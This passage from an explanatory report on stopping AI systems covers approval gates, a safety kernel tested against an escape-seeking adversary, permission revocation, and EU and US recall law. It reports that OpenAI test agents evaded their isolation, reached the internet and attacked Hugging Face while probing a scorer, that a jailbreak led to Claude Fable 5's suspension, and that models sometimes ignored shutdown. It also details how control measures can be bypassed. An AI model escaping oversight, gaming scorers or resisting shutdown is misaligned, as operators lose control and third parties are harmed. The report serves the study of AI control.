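The proofs show that, in a mathematical model of the gate's rules, the gate never releases a rejected action, never releases the same action twice, releases nothing from a cancelled run, and holds any action that needs approval until it is approved. One program proved these properties for requests that arrive one at a time. Another checked every possible order of requests for up to twelve combinations of run and action, covering about 75 million states. A third proved that the underlying conditions hold for any number of runs and actions. The gate only looks up what has already happened, so the undecidability of an agent's future behaviour does not affect it.

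Nobody has proved that the deployed code matches this model. Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations, and they never differed. By the 3/n bound used for shutdown tests, they would differ in fewer than one in four million operations of that kind. For a small case with two runs and two actions, the comparison covered all 14,580 possible steps. Another tool checked every possible timing of two competing requests in three small examples. In a separate test, none of 180,000 malformed messages obtained a release.

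This work found two faults. The first, in an early version, was that someone could resubmit a held action with the approval requirement switched off, and the gate would release it. A later approval could then release it again. The second was that a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after the gate had already released it. Khan fixed both, then tested the checks by deliberately putting five errors into the code, and the checks caught all five.

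No proof or test of the gate can show that an agent's actions reach it. That depends on complete mediation, the condition that every action with an outside effect passes through the mechanism that can block it. Without this condition, the gate could correctly refuse a refund while another tool paid it. A designer can enforce the condition in several ways:

| Measure | What it covers | What can still get past it |
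|---|---|---|
| Code around each tool that consults the gate | Tools that a developer remembered to include | Any other tool |
| An automatic search for tools without that code | Direct calls to known tools | Indirect calls and other people's software |
| An operating-system rule that lets a tool's process reach only the gate over the network | All network traffic from that process | Shared files, shared memory and messages to other programs on the same machine |
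| A further rule that blocks those channels | The channels it lists | Faults in the operating system, or a tool that gains extra privileges |

These measures also differ in what happens when a developer forgets to cover a tool. If the only safeguard is the code around each tool, the forgotten one acts without anyone noticing. With a network rule, it fails the first time somebody uses it, so the team finds the mistake and fixes it.

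SoundGate returns "release" and leaves the tool to perform the action. But the network rule lets the tool reach only the gate, so it cannot, for example, contact a bank to make a payment. A deployment therefore needs a trusted component on the other side of the barrier to make the payment, and that component must act only on a valid release.

The gate also depends on the person who makes the decisions. It can check that a decision came from someone with the operator's secret key, but it cannot detect whether the key was stolen or the operator approves everything without reading it. Khan designed both the gate and its tests, so it would be valuable for an independent team to try to get past it.

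### A kernel for an agent that resists

Khan mainly has a careful operator and an unreliable framework in mind. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, assume that the agent itself may be misaligned or under an attacker's control. Many products place their safety checks inside the agent's own program, where such an agent may be able to alter or skip them. The kernel is instead a separate program that authorises each consequential action, and Dobrin and Chmiel require four properties of it:

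- Separation: the kernel runs in its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or records.
- The only path: every consequential action passes through the kernel before it takes effect, and the deployment offers no other route.
- Failing closed: if the kernel is unreachable or its answer is invalid, the action does not happen. The agent also refuses to start without the kernel.
- Outside evidence: every permitted action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the kernel does not hold.

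The only-path property is the same as complete mediation, and it is just as hard to establish. Dobrin and Chmiel add a check that rejects a deployment if one of its control points is missing, and a background program that looks for permitted actions that bypassed a control point. The program can report a bypass only after it has happened, and the log has the same limit. If someone took over the kernel and made it approve everything, anyone with the operator's public key could detect this from the log, but only after the actions had taken effect.

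Dobrin and Chmiel also report a machine-checked theorem about failing closed. In a model of the system, a solver proved that if the gate passes a request while set to fail closed, then the kernel has given permission and no communication error has occurred:

gate passes AND set to fail closed ⇒ permission given AND no communication error.

The proof covers only one function in the code that actually runs. The function belongs to a circuit breaker, a part of the client software that stops sending requests for a while after the kernel has repeatedly failed. The function's inputs are the breaker's state (one of three), whether the waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. The proof shows that the function permits a request only when it should. This result is sound, but the project also includes twelve ordinary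 tests that establish the same thing. The code that checks signatures, keeps the log and applies the policy has tests but no proof.

In the most demanding test, Dobrin and Chmiel ran the kernel with a copy of their company's self-modifying AI system and an adversary built to escape control. Of the adversary's 1,000 attempted changes to the system, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused a further 300 attempts, 91 of them harmless. The adversary could forge credentials but was assumed unable to read the operator's signing key. The test recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm whether the permitted changes persisted. No outside team has yet attacked a live deployment.

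Dobrin and Chmiel exclude several threats. The kernel does not stop an attacker from influencing the model before the model acts, and it does not check the text the model writes. The kernel may leak information through its pattern of permissions and refusals. An attacker can flood it with requests until it stops working, and an operator can misuse her own key.

The kernel's most important omission for corrigibility is that it never examines text, including anything an agent writes to persuade its operator not to use the kill switch. A flood of requests cannot get an action approved, but it can stop the agent completely, which could be dangerous if the agent is an autopilot. Dobrin and Chmiel say that their kernel supplies corrigibility as a property of the deployment. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility as a property of the agent, and by that definition the kernel provides only a means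 of blocking an agent that resists.

### Why cancelling a permission does not end the work

A gate stops the actions that reach it, but an agent that runs for days may pass parts of its job to other agents and to other companies' services. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider what it takes to end all the work done under one permission.

In one version of the main example, a factory's purchasing agent reserves ten pumps with a supplier and queues a message asking a remote program to confirm the order. The factory then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access credential and sees the agent's process end. All three steps succeed. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so an hour later the remote program reads it and buys the pumps. The supplier checked the agent's permission when it took the reservation and does not check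 again.

Cancellation does not prevent this, because it is a request in MCP and A2A, the two protocols that Zhu and Wang discuss. The remote system may accept the request after the work can no longer be stopped. Revoking a credential prevents anyone from using it again, but does not undo the reservations, timers and further credentials the agent has already obtained with it.

Switching off the remote program would prevent the purchase, but it might also end work the program does for another department under a separate permission. Zhu and Wang therefore record which permissions are enough for each piece of work. If either permission A or permission B is enough, the work can continue after A ends, provided the system explicitly moves it to B. If the work needs both, it has to stop when A ends.

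They call their goal root-scoped quiescence. "Root" means the original permission from which the others derive, and the "cut" is the recorded moment when that permission ends. Quiescence holds when:

1. Nobody can grant or extend authority under the old permission after the cut.
2. Every service that can perform a protected action has put up a fence, after which it refuses any action under that permission.
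3. Every such action that was still open at the cut, or that a service accepted between the cut and its fence, has a receipt.
4. Every task, timer, credential or reservation that depended on the permission has ended, can have no further effect, or has moved to another sufficient permission.
5. Every message sent between services under the permission has exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired.

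The condition about messages covers a case that checking each service separately would miss, in which both services correctly report that they have nothing outstanding while a message is still travelling between them. Comparing totals could miss it too, because if the services sent ten messages and recorded ten outcomes, one outcome may be a duplicate and one message may still be on its way. The checker therefore matches each message to its own outcome.

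A stop takes as long as the slowest service takes to put up its fence. After that, nothing new can happen under the old permission. Suppose the cut happens at noon, and the bank puts up its fence after two seconds and the pump supplier after thirty. The supplier may still accept an order at 12:00:20, and the certificate will list that order but won't prevent it.

The checker can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the conditions hold, and "not quiescent" means it has found work still open. If evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. The verdict stays indeterminate if a supplier offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to inspect pending orders. Zhu and Wang show that no checker could do better, because two suppliers may look identical from outside while only one still has an order waiting.

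They prove that, under nine assumptions, the checker never falsely declares quiescence. One assumption is again complete mediation, now for every service on a list drawn up in advance. Their experiments support the fence in particular. When the controller only cancelled the work, the late action still took effect in both cases tried, and it also took effect after a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service refused the same action in both cases, even after a restart. The experiments covered 17 small scenarios on one machine with simulated services, so they show that the rules work as designed, but not that any real bank or supplier follows them.

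A certificate of quiescence does not mean that the agent has stopped running or that anyone has reversed its earlier actions. If the supplier shipped the pumps before the cut, somebody still has to send them back.

### A worked claim

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds of up to £100 and wants to claim that it can stop these refunds. It puts a gate like Khan's between the agent and a small payment program, the only program that can contact the bank. The payment program starts a refund only if the gate released it less than two seconds earlier, and it never has more than four released refunds waiting or in progress. The bank completes or rejects every request within five seconds.

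The two-second limit closes a gap in the cancellation clause. Without the limit, the gate could release a refund just before the operator cancelled the run, and a stalled tool could pay it an hour later. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel also issues permissions that expire.

The shop could then make this claim:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What stops? | All refunds from the cancelled run. The agent may go on computing. |
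| Who stops them? | The operator on duty, using her own key. |
| How fast? | The gate releases nothing new after 0.05 seconds. The last refund lands within 0.05 + 2 + 5 = 7.05 seconds. At most four refunds, worth £400, can land after she cancels. |
| Under which assumptions? | Only the payment program can reach the bank. The gate, the payment program and the operating system work as intended. Nobody has stolen the operator's key. The bank keeps to its five seconds. |
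| On what evidence? | Proofs of the gate's rules, tests that compare them with the code, attempts to reach the bank from the agent's machine, the bank's written terms, and regular drills on live runs. |

The 0.05-second figure is cautious. On one workstation, Khan's gate typically took 0.007 to 0.011 seconds to record a decision on disk. The shop would have to measure its own system, using many drills. Even if 60 drills all met the limit, the shop could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in twenty would miss it.

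The time starts when the operator cancels, not when the agent goes wrong. If the agent pays a false refund of £50 every minute and she notices and cancels after half an hour, the shop has lost £1,500, and the £400 limit covers only losses after that. This is Wiener's problem of the operator who does not know in time. The shop can reduce the loss by requiring approval for unusual refunds, but faster software will not help her notice sooner.

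The claim does not cover the agent's willingness to stop or anyone's legal power to order a stop. If the agent could pass work to other companies, the shop would need a fence at each of them before it could claim that the work had ended.

Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. It states a claim about a system in a particular setting and gives evidence for each step and assumption. OpenAI took up the idea for the training of its most advanced models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). A gate could support one claim in such a case, that people can block a model's outside actions while it trains. Stopping the training itself requires more, because cancelling one agent's run leaves the training program running and the saved copies of the model in place.

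If the model is trained with the gate in place, it also learns from the gate's decisions, and blocked actions could bias it as interruptions biased the warehouse robot. The safety case would then need evidence about the learning algorithm as well as the gate.

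## 2024 to 2026: Recall by order of an outside authority

Unlike the shop in the refund example, a regulator or court doesn't hold the key to the gate. To stop the agent, it needs the legal power to order someone else to act, and the recipient of that order must still control the system.

### Recall and the stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a recall, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. Deployers are the companies, public bodies and people who use the system in their work. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. If hospitals are using a faulty diagnostic program, a recall aims to switch it off there, while a withdrawal aims to prevent further sales.

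Under this definition, a measure counts as a recall because of its aim, whether or not it succeeds. A provider that told every customer to delete a program would probably have recalled it, even if some customers kept it. A recall in the legal sense therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody is still running the system.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the Act also requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to make this possible, and the deployer's staff do the stopping. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that no public authority has the power to press the button, and that the Act does not define a safe state. The definition matters because a robot that stops when it loses power could injure a patient it is holding.

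This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed it. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system for one of the listed uses that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without a stop button.

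The duty concerns whether people can stop the system, whatever its goals. The Act comes closest to addressing resistance in a recital, an explanatory passage that calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

Public authorities have slower powers. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator misses the deadline, the authority must act itself. Perez classes this as a power over what is on the market, but notes that a recall can also disable a system already in use.

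A different power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a formal dialogue, in which the provider can offer safeguards that the Commission then makes binding. Perez reports that a provider that doesn't comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

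The Act defines recall for a system but also uses the word for a model, without a separate definition. Recalling a model that runs on its provider's servers would most obviously mean disabling access to it. It is much less clear what the provider would have to do if the model's files were already on other people's computers.

### Orders that American law does not yet provide for

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping any training in progress and switching off the model and any derivatives the developer still controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

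Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular kind of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents defined in the bill. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, these include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

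Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without the required switch would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could not defy an order for long. A company that earned $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could pay the penalty out of revenue. For the largest developers, compliance would depend less on the fine than on their reluctance to break the law openly.

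Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year. Perez reports that by 4 October it had gone to a House subcommittee but had not become law. No existing American AI law does what the bill would do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but neither gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

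Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found binding stop provisions in only seven. Three of the seven apply to AI systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's new one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated body is ready to use it. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a provider to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

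### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States nevertheless used export controls to bring about a recall in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A second version, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

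In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Perez cites an Axios report whose headline says the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

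The legal order was therefore narrower than the recall. A company that had checked its users' citizenship could have complied while continuing to serve Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need such controls. If developers adopt them, the same order would no longer cut off American users.

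The government has not published the directive, so its reasons are known mostly second-hand. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Officials described the method to the company as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no method that broadly bypassed the safeguards. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but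 wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

The objection about process is persuasive, since outsiders cannot check a decision whose reasons are secret. The technical dispute is harder to judge. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and its argument about the rest of the industry assumes that officials would treat a gap in a weaker model's safeguards the same way. Officials may have thought that even a narrow gap mattered more in the safeguards of a model this capable.

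Access to Fable 5 returned in stages and was restored worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez observes that existing stop provisions contain almost nothing about when a system may return, so even this informal sequence of evidence, repair and return went further than most of them.

### Why the order worked

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so customers sent requests over the network and received replies but never held its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. One company could therefore withdraw it from all users at once by refusing their requests. In the shutdown tests described earlier, Fable 5 did not register a stop in about 6% of trials on one collection of tasks, but this made no difference to the recall, which did not require the model to comply.

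The episode is evidence that an authority can have a hosted model taken out of use quickly if the provider is willing to obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but called it a legal directive and complied the same day. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a provider refuses, or hides a copy that it keeps running for itself.

Even a successful order to the model's provider may leave an agent partly running. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt one:

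1. the model, which produces the agent's next instruction;
2. the connections to tools and outside services;
3. the server that runs the agent's own program;
4. the servers that run the model;
5. the processors in those servers;
6. the power supply.

Different companies often control these. When a model's provider cuts off access, a customer's agent program can still finish the steps it has started, and may be able to switch to another company's model. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several places at once. Zhu and Wang's quiescence certificates deal with the technical side of this problem, but no authority can yet require one.

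### Copies that nobody can call back

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. They can later remove the files from their websites and ask others to do the same, but existing copies continue to work. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies.

SB 1047 allowed for this limit by covering only the derivatives that a developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, which it could not have done anyway. The bill would therefore have required less of a developer once it gave up control, even though a regulator would have had more reason for concern.

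An authority could instead order the large websites that distribute models to remove one. This would make the model harder to find but leave copies on private machines, much as removing a search result makes a newspaper article harder to find without deleting it. None of the forty instruments that Perez examined gives an authority this power.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photographs. Perez considers this kind of order promising for AI because it targets the model itself, which contains the dangerous ability. But the FTC relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied. Copying weights takes little time, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

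Researchers have also proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their permission to run. In principle, this could stop even a published model, since every copy needs a processor. But an authority would first have to get such processors into use, and older or foreign ones would remain. The authority would also need to know which model a processor was running, or it would have to switch off lawful work too.

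Whether a developer hosts its model or publishes the weights therefore matters more for recall than anything about the model's character. A developer that hosts its model can claim the ability to withdraw it from all users, but once the weights are published, the developer can claim only that it will stop distributing them.

### An attack with no known source

A recall order also needs a recipient. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, whose report Perez cites, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

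According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew its source, so a regulator with full power to shut down OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to send the order to OpenAI.

Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by defending its own systems, without knowing whose agents were responsible. This kind of stop is useful because the victim doesn't need to identify the source or get anyone's cooperation, but it protects only that victim. The agents could have turned to another target while OpenAI still thought its test was under control.

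The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped either. Its list of incidents includes loss of control, which fits the case well, but an order could come only after someone had recognised the incident. Tom's Hardware also describes the power as applying to deployed models, so it might not cover an internal test.

Perez suggests making certain actions reversible for a time, such as by holding a payment before it settles. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the problem. If a bank holds an agent's transfers for 24 hours and somebody discovers the fault after ten hours, the bank can cancel them all. If discovery takes nine days, as it did for OpenAI after the July attack began, the bank can cancel only the transfers from the last day.

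*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The lawsuit came four months after the agents had done their damage, but it may change how companies run such tests.

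### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how stopping works in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 separately, working from the same summaries and news reports. They answered three questions about each incident:

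1. Was an AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anyone have stopped it, and if the means were missing, was the gap technical or legal?

The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some necessary part was missing. Perez classed the missing part as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. He gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its critics documented inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it.

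Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies stopped 76 by their own decision, agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Technical cut-offs stopped only 32. Perez takes this as support for his main argument that stopping AI depends more on institutions than on switches.

The 80% figure should be interpreted carefully because the database may omit faults that were caught early. Suppose a company catches 95 dangerous faults before they hurt anyone and misses five that become news. The database may contain only those five, all unstopped. Perez acknowledges this bias. He also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he recorded no stop. That is reasonable for a study of interruption, but it leaves out many decisions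 that an ordinary reader would call a recall.

The two AI coders agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. On the second question they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, which gives a chance-corrected score of

(0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.32,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by fixed rules, and resolved most doubtful cases against his own argument. He registered these rules publicly before applying them to the whole collection, but after both coders had finished and he had seen a sample of their disagreements. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the coders had agreed, and changed five.

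The finding about missing law has a more serious weakness. Perez told the coders to treat the spread of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that what victims mainly lack is a duty on platforms to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen out such material in advance, which is a technical gap. In 249 of the 506 legal cases, both coders cited this rule in their explanations. The result changes a great deal with the treatment of those 249:

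| Treatment of the 249 cases | Legal gaps | All gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as legal, as Perez does | 506 | 632 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 257 | 383 | 67% |
| Count them as technical | 257 | 632 | 41% |

Perez tested a smaller change to 78 cases he had settled by a related rule, and the legal share fell no lower than 68%. He acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how one classifies these harms. His claim holds up reasonably well if the deepfake cases are left out, but not if they are all counted as technical.

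His data show the opposite for agents. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the missing part was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. The pattern was similar for physical harms, with 51 technical gaps and 13 legal ones. A new power to order a stop would therefore do little for many of these systems until somebody built a way to stop them.

Perez also found only two incidents in the record that he classed as a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up an unrelated political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system protecting itself. Only six of the 30 technical gaps among agents involved software agents, and the data end two months before the attack on Hugging Face.
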